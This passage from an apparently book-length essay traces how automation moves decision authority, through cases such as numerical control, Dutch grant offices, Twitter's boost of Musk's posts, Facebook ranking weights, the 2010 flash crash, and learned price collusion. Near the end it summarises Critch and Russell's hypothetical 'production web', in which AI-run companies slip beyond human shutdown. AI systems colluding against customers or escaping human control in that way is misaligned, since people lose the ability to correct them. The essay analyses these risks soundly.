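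### Two ways to automate a machine tool

*Social Choice in Machine Design*, by the historian David Noble, compares two ways of automating the machine tools that cut metal parts. General Electric developed the first, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. From 1949 to 1959 the US Air Force and MIT worked on numerical control, in which a programmer describes the part mathematically and software converts the description into commands for the cutting tool.

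Record-playback and numerical control both automate the cutting, so an economist would count much the same task substitution for each. But the machinist still decides how to cut the part under record-playback, while under numerical control that decision can move to an office.

Noble argues that numerical control did not win on its merits. The military spent $62 million on development alone, the early machines performed poorly, and small firms could not afford them. The developers had assumed that the software would be trivial because they did not realize how much machinists knew. *The politics of programming*, a Rough Type blog post by Nicholas Carr, describes how General Electric and Westinghouse rushed to adopt numerical control without giving rival methods a chance. In Noble's account, the technology appealed to managers partly because it let them take decisions away from skilled machinists.

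Noble has better evidence on why large companies chose numerical control than on how it affected machinists in general. In an exchange of letters in *The New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows both questioned his account of its effect on machinists. Kuttner, who ran a company that made software for machine shops, wrote that the aerospace plants in Noble's study had fewer than 10 percent of the installed machines. Those plants did separate programming from cutting, but most machines were in small job shops. Kuttner thought numerical control gave machinists more scope there, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

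### From the counter clerk to the system designer

Software designers gained similar power in Dutch government offices. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces two services, student grants and traffic fines, over several decades.

Officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print letters. But to print standard letters, officials had to sort their decisions into standard categories, and to do that they had to collect standard information. Automating each step therefore forced the office to formalize the step before it.

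By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each student's grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided. A person considered the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the staff who remained worked on the system or answered questions about it.

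The change in traffic fines was more sudden. Before 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each take a speeding driver's circumstances into account. Afterwards a camera photographed the license plate, and a computer at a new collection agency sent the fine. A prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver proved a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

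Parliament changed the law in both cases, so some of the officials' authority went to elected politicians, and students no longer depended on an official's opinion of their car. But laws contain vague terms, and somebody has to define each one exactly before a computer can apply it. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the designers and legal staff who do this have become the new policy makers. In the student grant system, they turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

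These examples are good evidence that authority can concentrate among designers when a large, centralized agency applies detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis do not claim that the same will happen in teaching, nursing or policing.

### An order from the owner

Engineers who design automated systems often take orders from someone else. In February 2023, President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got nearly 29 million views on Twitter (now X), while a post by Elon Musk, the company's owner, got about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the office that night, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which was based on interviews and internal documents. His deputies had told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it.

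Platformer reported that by the next afternoon the engineers had multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted him from a rule that stops any one account from flooding the feed. Musk called the report "bogus" (Mollman, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, 2023). He said a review of his likes and views over six months disproved it, though he acknowledged a brief bug (Engadget, *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, 2023).

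Later measurements fit the report better than the denial. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, found that from February 13 to 16, views of Musk's posts rose far above their early February level, while views of Biden's did not. The share of viewers who liked or shared Musk's posts stayed about the same, so greater interest in his posts does not explain the rise.

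Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared what 376 American users saw that month in Twitter's ranked feed with what they would have seen in chronological order. Musk appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 users but in the chronological feeds of only 94. Biden's official account, the next most visible, fell from 74 users to 68 under the ranking. Accounts that Musk replied to or shared also tended to gain visibility. The data came from an earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which had found that the ranking promoted Musk more than any other account by a wide margin, so the two studies are not independent.

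Together, these studies and the internal documents make a deliberate boost likely. However, a ranked feed normally favors popular accounts, and none of the studies had access to Twitter's code or could confirm who gave the order.

If Platformer is right, the engineers had the skill to change the ranking but little say in whether to do it. Musk had recently fired a senior engineer who told him that views of his posts were falling partly because people had lost interest in him. The engineers also could not fully explain the original ranking. Some of them estimated that it had been showing Musk's posts only about half as often as it should, and they found it easier to override the result than to find out why. The change also had an unintended effect. Gravino and colleagues found that use of a hashtag calling on people to block Musk increased more than tenfold.

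### The number five at Facebook

Boosting one account has a fairly predictable effect. Facebook attempted something much harder in 2018, when it changed how it ranked posts for all its users. People had been commenting and sharing less, and in December 2017 the company quickly planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", according to CNN Business reporter Metz.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the point values Facebook used to score posts. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a family photograph with 200 likes and two substantial comments would get 260 points. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 40 likes, 20 angry reactions and ten substantial comments would get 440.

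Facebook correctly predicted that people would spend less time on the platform, and the decline in comments slowed. It was less prepared for how publishers and politicians would respond. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

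*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a Facebook employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could encourage spam and abuse. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook had lowered the weight of an angry reaction from 5 in 2017 to 4 in 2018, but did not cut it to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

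Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that this story overemphasizes anger, since Facebook gave all five new emoji the same weight. That is a fair point, and angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. In the example, the quarrelsome post would still have 340 points, mostly from comments, if angry reactions counted for nothing.

Executives caused much of the delay. In 2020 staff proposed to stop favoring posts that long chains of strangers were likely to share, and Mark Zuckerberg said he would not launch the change widely if it significantly reduced the new metric. So for much of this period Facebook is a poor example of a system that nobody could control. Staff knew about the problem and had a remedy, but those with the authority to use it preferred to protect engagement.

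A fault in Facebook's scoring system is better evidence for loss of control. Facebook tried to hold back harmful posts by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Staff had a control that appeared to work, but it did not hold back the posts that had spread furthest.

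### What can engineers specify in a learned model?

Facebook's weights were at least numbers that a person could read. In January 2026 X published code for a system with far fewer handwritten rules. According to its documentation, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a piece of information that an engineer has chosen to include, such as an author's follower count, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb. Instead, a neural network based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, uses what each user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how that user will react to a new post.

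Engineers still make important choices around the model. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026), a guide to the version released that May, counts 19 signals of engagement and more than ten content filters. Someone has to choose the filters and decide which reactions the model should predict. If the system combines several predictions into one score, someone also has to decide how much weight each gets. Suppose one post has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while another has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply. The first post scores higher, 15 to 12, if a reply counts as much as ten likes, but the second scores higher, 10.4 to 7, if a reply counts as much as two.

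As with learning models in trading, though, nobody can look up the rule that produced a result. To correct a ranking that favors angry posts, engineers have to change the objective or the training data, then test what happens. These tests can measure how today's users react, but not how publishers and political parties will adapt a year later. Predicting that adaptation was already Facebook's main difficulty when its ranking used weights that anyone on the team could read.

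A special boost for one person would probably be easier to see in such a system, because an engineer might have to add it as an exception outside the model. Published code would reveal it only if X runs that code without additions.

### Do computers move decisions up or down?

Social media companies are unusual in how much power their owners have over a single product. In manufacturing, computers have centralized some decisions and decentralized others. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, a 2013 working paper published in *Management Science* in 2014, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues distinguished technology that makes it easier to find something out from technology that makes it easier to ask someone else.

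Suppose a fault stops a machine ten times a year. Teaching the operator to handle it costs $500 a year, and each call to the plant manager costs $80. Ten calls would cost $800, so the firm teaches the operator and lets her decide. If better communication cuts the cost of a call to $40, the calls cost only $400 a year and the manager decides instead. If new software then cuts the cost of teaching her to $300, the firm returns the decision to the operator.

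To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews from 2006 with plant managers at about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves. The researchers matched the answers with separate data on each firm's software.

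Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that combines a company's data on orders, stocks and machines. They had less in firms with an intranet, an internal communication network. Both differences were modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically reliable. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. They seemed to have less in firms with an intranet, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Since computer-aided manufacturing grew out of numerical control, the finding on workers fits Kuttner's job shops better than Noble's aerospace plants.

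Firms that trust their plant managers might buy different software, so Bloom and colleagues also used factors that firms did not choose, such as their distance from the German town where the leading supplier of planning software is based. The results became stronger, which makes it more plausible that technology caused the differences in decision authority. The data cover only medium-sized manufacturers, however, and predate current AI.

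Their theory also explains why AI might not follow the pattern for information technology. If a machine takes over the most routine problems instead of helping people solve them, the worker makes fewer decisions while the manager makes as many as before. For example, if an operator handles 70 of every 100 problems and the manager handles the other 30, a machine that takes the 40 most common ones from the operator leaves each of them with 30. An AI assistant that explains lending rules to a clerk could give her more authority, but the same model could summarize every clerk's files for headquarters, making it easier to decide everything there.

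### When the supplier changes the model

Authority can also pass from a firm to its AI suppliers. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion that the Bank of England and the FCA held with financial firms and other experts. Members said that firms can have little control over the changes suppliers make to AI models, often at short notice. A firm may not know how a model works or when the next update is due, which makes the risk harder to assess.

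A supplier's update might reduce an applicant's estimated risk of default from 7 to 5 percent. The lender with the 6 percent cut-off would then approve the loan, although nobody there had decided to be more generous. The supplier would not have decided this either, since it may not know the lender's cut-off or how the lender uses the estimate. If ten lenders used the same model, all ten would become more generous on the same day. Members of the AI Consortium were concerned about this kind of shared risk.

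The lender could move its cut-off, test each update on old applications before using it, or insist on a contract that lets it keep the previous version. But these precautions require staff who understand the model, and a firm may have bought the model because it had no such staff. Members thought smaller firms were more comfortable relying on outside products and might struggle to build the necessary expertise quickly. They also doubted that a firm could always turn a system off safely, because a kill switch might interrupt payments that other firms depend on.

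The minutes do not identify who said what or measure how often updates cause trouble, so they are better evidence that people in finance recognize the problem than of how common it is.

### Three questions about control

People who own a system, build it or have the right to overrule it can appear to control it. One test of actual control is whether they can change the system's objective (including its weights and thresholds), predict the effect of a change, and undo it in time. Google's staff came close to meeting all three conditions when they raised advertising prices in steps small enough to escape notice. In other cases, different people met each condition, or nobody did.

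| Case | Who could change the objective? | Who could predict the effect? | Who could undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Parliament, and designers where the law was vague | Designers, since they wrote the rules out in full | Parliament and designers; a court, if a student sued |
| Twitter in February 2023, if the report is right | Musk | Engineers, for Musk's reach but not for the backlash | Musk |
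| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Executives | Staff, in part | Executives, who took more than two years |
| X's learned ranking | Engineers and their managers | Engineers, only by testing | Engineers, if they keep an earlier version |
| Lender with a supplier's model | Supplier for the model, lender for the cut-off | Neither of them alone | Supplier; the lender only if its contract or a replacement allows it |

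Answers to the second question are the easiest to exaggerate, because engineers who understand how a system works may still be poor at predicting how people will respond to it. Written forecasts, made before each change and compared with the results, would be better evidence than the engineers' confidence.

The third question also covers the effects of a setting. Facebook could restore a ranking weight to its old value as soon as its executives agreed. But some European political parties had told the company that they had changed their policy positions to do better under the new ranking, and Facebook could not change those positions back.

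## Who chooses a market outcome when each firm sets only its own goals?

Facebook's executives could change a ranking weight for everyone because one company ran the whole system, but nobody runs a market that way. Each firm controls only its own programs, while the price depends on what all of them do together, so it can collapse or stay too high without anyone having chosen that. In a small example of this, the boot shop and the oven shop lost almost half their possible sales even though each shop's bidding software followed its instructions.

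### Five percent in four and a half minutes

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The standard account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares.

The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. News reports identified the company as Waddell & Reed, which said it had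 not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On May 6, the program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

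Volume is a poor guide to how many contracts investors want to own. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If trading firms then buy and resell the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no new investor wants any. Something similar happened that afternoon, because many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and keep few contracts for long.

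| Time | What happened | What the firms involved wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program begins to sell | To protect the fund's shares |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls 3 percent | To keep their holdings small |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts, many with one another, and end up with only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7 percent | To avoid holding contracts in a falling market |
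| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt E-mini trading for five seconds | To prevent a cascade of falling prices |
| From about 2:45 | Trading firms' systems pause, and many firms stop buying individual shares | To check their data and limit their losses |

Arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares by buying cheap E-mini futures and selling the matching shares. By the time of the halt, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

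Some shares had hardly any real buyers left. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites an account in which the consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The absurd prices came from placeholder quotes, which dealers post far from the market price only because the rules require them to quote something. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

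The exchange's halt and the firms' own pauses seem to have had opposite effects. The halt stopped all E-mini trades at once but still let new orders arrive, so buyers had time to return, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The firms' separate pauses removed buyers while others' sell orders kept coming. Stopping a program when prices look wrong is good practice for a single firm, and regulators require firms to be able to do it. The CFTC and SEC staffs pointed out that one firm's withdrawal may hardly matter, but a crisis can develop if many withdraw together.

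### Who or what caused the crash?

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), defended the fund's sale as ordinary hedging and said that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the E-minis traded that day. But much of that volume was the same contracts passing back and forth, so the figure is less reassuring than it sounds. A better comparison is with the holdings of the firms that usually bridge the gap between buyers and sellers. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade over four days to show that these firms never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

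Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders bought and sold in much the same pattern during the fall as on the three days before. The slower firms, called market makers in the paper, changed their behavior. So the fast programs apparently did not malfunction. They kept to a strategy that worked for their owners on ordinary days. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that this contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The regulators' staffs had drawn on an early version of the same research, so the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

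In 2015 US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had helped cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full record of E-mini orders, accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship with later price movements. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and argue that even if he did, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

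Aldrich and colleagues' simulation supports the regulators' explanation that a large, badly executed sale hit a nervous market. They are less sure why prices recovered. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the market later and later, and the recovery began just after the most delayed reports were first labeled as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again, and not only because of the halt. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

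Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on the links between markets. They present suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the fund dependent on buyers in one market and made its sale extremely expensive.

The dispute over which firm's conduct mattered most may never end, because outsiders cannot inspect the programs that traded that day or run the afternoon again. No one in any of these accounts decided that the market should fall by 5 percent. Even if Sarao was guilty, he would have been trying to make money on his own trades.

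### How can programs learn to keep prices high?

Many of the firms involved in the flash crash lost money, but it was over in minutes. Programs can also produce an outcome that benefits firms for years while costing their customers money.

Suppose two fuel stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price, it earns $150 that day and the other earns $30. If both charge the low price, each earns $60. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. But if the other station responds to a cut by charging the low price for the next two days, the station that cut first earns 150 + 60 + 60 = $270 over three days, instead of $300. The threat of this response keeps both prices high. Economists call this collusion when the firms' strategies reward high prices and punish cuts. Managers can arrange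 it in a secret meeting, but the same incentives exist without one.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could find such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. The situation is the set of prices that all the firms charged recently. After each round, the program updates the score for the price it has just tried:

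new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ how much future profit counts. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, an old score of 800, a profit of 100 and a best next score of 850 give a new score of 806.5. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. Because the scores include future profit, a price cut that provokes a rival can get a low score even if it earned a high profit at the time.

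Calvano and colleagues gave the programs no information about the market, no instruction to collude and no way to communicate. They ran 1,000 contests in each experiment. The programs typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Prices fell as more firms competed, but substantial collusion remained with three or four firms. Collusion also persisted when the firms differed or demand was uncertain.

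Responses to price cuts matter because high prices can also result from poor learning. In an earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, programs with no memory of past actions also produced high prices, even though they could not punish a rival for cutting prices. A firm would presumably replace a program that missed easy profits, but would have no reason to replace one that colludes successfully.

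The main weakness is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. If they changed prices once a day, 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, and even at one change per minute they would take about seven months. Real demand and rivals would change in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues chose slow learners on purpose, to see what the programs would eventually learn, and report that prices began to rise long before the programs settled.

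### Fuel stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this to study real prices. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers based their estimates on adoption by a station's headquarters, which a single station does not control.

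Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Co-author Daniel Ershov put that increase at 30 percent in a talk announced by MSI (2024), a marketing research organization. If the margin were 8 cents a liter, for example, drivers would pay 2.4 cents more per liter.

Lower costs or more accurate demand predictions alone would not easily explain this pattern, because stations without competitors should have gained from them as well. But Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software, and they could not examine how it worked. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or their designers may have written a rule to match any rival's increase. In the second case, a person's choice helped produce the result. The study provides strong evidence that prices rose,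 but much weaker evidence that the programs learned to raise them.

### Trading programs and language models

Speculators in financial markets can collude by trading less. A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price makes money by buying, but every purchase pushes the price up and reveals some of what he knows. If several speculators know this, competition makes each of them buy more, and they use up the profit faster than if they all held back.

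In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) modeled such a market and replaced the speculators with programs that learn by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, without agreement, communication or intent. Prices then contained less information about the asset's value, which harms everyone who relies on them.

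Dou and colleagues found two ways in which trading programs came to hold back from heavy trading and all profit as a result. In the first, which they call "artificial intelligence", a program treats an unusual price as a sign that another program has traded too heavily, and responds by trading heavily itself. This occurs when prices reveal little and random orders from other traders seldom disturb them. In the second, which they call "artificial stupidity", heavy trading loses money a few times by bad luck, so the program gives it a low score and rarely tries it again. The program therefore doesn't gather the evidence that heavy trading would have been profitable. When this happens to every program, they all trade less heavily and make more money.

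In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the former risk manager Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. That is a fair point about blame, and it matters in court because competition law typically targets explicit agreements. But it does not contradict the finding that the programs made extra money at other traders' expense. The Wharton paper had not completed peer review by July 2025, and its market is simulated, so it cannot show that any real trading programs behave this way.

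All of these simulations used fairly simple learning programs. Language models enter such a market with knowledge from their training instead of starting with guesses. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published in a European Central Bank bulletin, compared the two kinds in simulated financial decisions. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to something like an extreme bank run, in which everyone withdraws money because others might. The language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved unpredictably and differed from one another.

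This result concerns runs, so it is not evidence about whether language models would keep prices high. It does suggest that a firm's choice of software can affect the stability of a whole market. An engineer who picks the type of model that makes the most money for her employer has no particular reason to consider that effect and may be unable to predict it.

### The Bank of England simulates a herd

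In April 2026 a committee of the British Parliament published a letter from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden disagreed and described tests the Bank is developing with counterparts abroad to examine how AI agents might trade. The tests focus on herding, in which many agents sell at the same moment and worsen a fall in prices, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

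Herding worries central banks because firms that use the same model may all sell at once. Suppose ten firms each use their own model, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of selling everything on any given day. The chance that all ten sell on the same day is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model and receive the same data, the chance is 5 percent, or roughly one trading day a month. A regulator who examined each firm alone would find the same 5 percent risk in both cases.

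According to The Insider, the Bank is also studying whether developers could reduce herding by adjusting the agents' objective functions to reflect public policy aims. An agent could, for example, lose points for selling into a market that is already falling fast. This would give public authorities a say in goals that firms now set for themselves. But a firm that bears the losses will want its agent to sell early, and giving every agent the same penalty could make them behave even more alike.

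The letter describes work in progress. The Bank had raised the same concern in a paper summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. Breeden returned to it in a June 2026 speech in Portugal, warning that agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all responding the same way to one signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she also doubted that regulators could rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do.

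### Haven't markets always worked this way?

Markets have always produced results that nobody chose. No baker or customer sets the price of bread for a whole city, and share prices crashed in 1929 without computers. The owners of two fuel stations could always keep prices high by watching each other's signs, without discussing them. People can't have lost authority over the market price to software if nobody had it before.

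The objection is right about the price itself. But people in a market could sometimes see a bad result developing and refuse to go along with it, or stop it, and software may take that opportunity away.

Automated trading can reduce people's control over market outcomes through its speed, and the evidence for this is good. In the flash crash, the last 1.7 percent of the E-mini's fall took about 15 seconds. Some firms switched to manual trading, but their staff could follow only a few securities because volume had risen almost tenfold. The exchange's automatic halt stopped trading when people could not react in time. Speed also had one advantage, since most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m.

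The evidence that correlated models cause crashes is much weaker. In simulations, learning programs can all sell at once, and financial firms have told British regulators that they worry about depending on the same AI suppliers, but nobody has shown that shared models caused a real crash. The flash crash came instead from how the different programs and goals of the fund, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs interacted.

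The argument about refusal is plausible but the hardest to test. A cartel run by people needs each manager's consent, and a manager can refuse, undercut the others or report them. When programs learn to keep prices high, nobody has to consent, so nobody gets the chance to object. Calvano and colleagues' simulations show that programs can learn to do this, but not how often human managers used to refuse, and plenty of cartels found willing members. Refusal also doesn't always help. On May 6, 2010, many of the people whose systems had paused saw prices falling and declined to buy, which was prudent for each firm but made the fall worse.

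The people who write a market's rules do have authority over the joint result. None of the existing market-wide trading halts triggered during the flash crash. Within weeks the SEC approved a trial of a halt for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. Officials chose that figure and could change it. Learned collusion is harder to control with this kind of rule, because a regulator can see that a price has moved 10 percent but cannot see what fuel would have cost if the stations had competed.

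### The production web

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine a far more extreme case in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. Their "production web" is a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast. Companies adopt AI tools that recommend business decisions, then let the tools make them. The most automated companies grow fastest, and they increasingly buy from and sell to one another. Each pursues its own production targets, none of which includes human welfare. By the time people realize this, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies keep using up resources that people, but not machines, need to survive.

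No company in the story plans this, just as no firm planned the flash crash. But the scenario also assumes that machines can do nearly all work, including management, and that the companies stay profitable while selling less and less to people. Governments must also fail to act for years, although Jedlička's examples of organized resistance suggest that many people would press them to act.

The comparison with the flash crash is most useful for considering who could call a halt. Every E-mini trade ran on one exchange's computers, and stopping them for five seconds did the public almost no harm. The companies in the production web share no exchange, and stopping them would interrupt people's supply of food and power.

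## Why do exposure indices and employment statistics miss transfers of authority?

A government looking for early signs of something like the production web would probably start with figures on how many people have jobs and how much of their work AI could do. Researchers publish many such figures but designed them to study labor, and people in a workplace can lose most of their authority over decisions while keeping their jobs.

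### Two offices with the same model

Suppose two lenders each have an office of 100 underwriters who decide 50,000 loan applications a year, and both install the same scoring model. Office A keeps all 100 underwriters. They now merely confirm the model's decisions on 47,500 of the applications, and headquarters chooses the cut-off score. Office B keeps only 40 underwriters, but they set the cut-off themselves, revise it every quarter and correct the model's errors.

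Each underwriter at Office A used to decide 500 applications a year and now decides 25. At Office B, the 60 people who left lost their decision authority along with their jobs, but the 40 who stayed control the rule for all 50,000 applications. Employment statistics would show a loss only at Office B.

### How an exposure score works

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on a scoring rule from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used human raters and the language model GPT-4 to label tasks from O*NET, a US database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. A task is E1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality, E2 if that would require additional software built on the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

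An occupation's score depends on how much weight E2 tasks get. Suppose underwriting consists of ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, five are E2 and three are E0. Eloundou and colleagues' α measure counts only E1 tasks and gives a score of 0.2. Their β measure also counts E2 tasks at half weight and gives 0.45, while ζ counts them fully and gives 0.7. All three scores describe the occupation, so they would be the same for Office A and Office B, and would have been the same before either office bought a model.

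Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with more than half exposed. The half weight that β gives E2 tasks is a judgment that no data can settle. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares a newer index with the dominant one from 2023 and finds that they differ most in how much they count exposure that depends on software nobody has built yet. In the example, giving E2 tasks full weight would move underwriters from below 50 percent to above it without any change in the technology.

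Other recent indices try to measure what AI agents could take over, not only what a chatbot could speed up. For *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks on four levels. At the lowest level, an agent has no meaningful role. At the second, it assists a person step by step. Under partial delegation, it completes substantial parts of the task, but a person still does an essential step or reviews the work. Under full delegation, a person only assigns the task and accepts the result. Weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 percent of working time goes to tasks that people could at least partly delegate, but only 2.5 percent to tasks they could delegate in full.

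Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño argue that exposure measures how much help a worker gets, while delegation "measures a change of owner". Although delegation seems much closer to authority, their scores have a correlation of 0.93 across occupations with those of Eloundou and colleagues, so the two indices rank occupations almost identically. By "owner" they mean whoever carries out the task, which can change even if the same person chooses its goal. They also rate what is technically possible, so the two offices would again get the same score.

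### What people hand over to Claude

Usage data record what people do with AI. One of the main sources is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) was still the latest edition in mid-November, according to the company's dashboard.

The index distinguishes automation, in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, from augmentation, in which the two work together. Automation includes tasks the user assigns in a single instruction, such as translating a document, and tasks the user directs through a series of corrections, such as making an email more casual. In a 2025 edition, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use on its website. Companies use the interface to connect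 Claude to their own software, so a person may never see each exchange. On the website, augmentation rose from 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026, PPC Land reports.

The split between automation and augmentation does not show who has authority. A lawyer who tells Claude to translate a contract automates the translation but still decides whether to sign. A manager who discusses ten job applicants with Claude at length and then hires the one it recommends might count as augmentation, although Claude may have had more influence over the result.

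Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides on its own, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). The average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product for programming and other long tasks, than in ordinary conversations. About two-thirds of that gap arises because people delegate a larger share of the work in the same kinds of task. For example, writing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds in the chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

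Of these measures, this scale comes closest to counting a machine's decisions, but it measures how many choices a task leaves open. Designing a game scores high because it involves many choices, while calculations score low. A calculation used to refuse a thousand loans would probably score low, even though it matters much more to the applicants than a game's design does to its players.

### Counting jobs and firms

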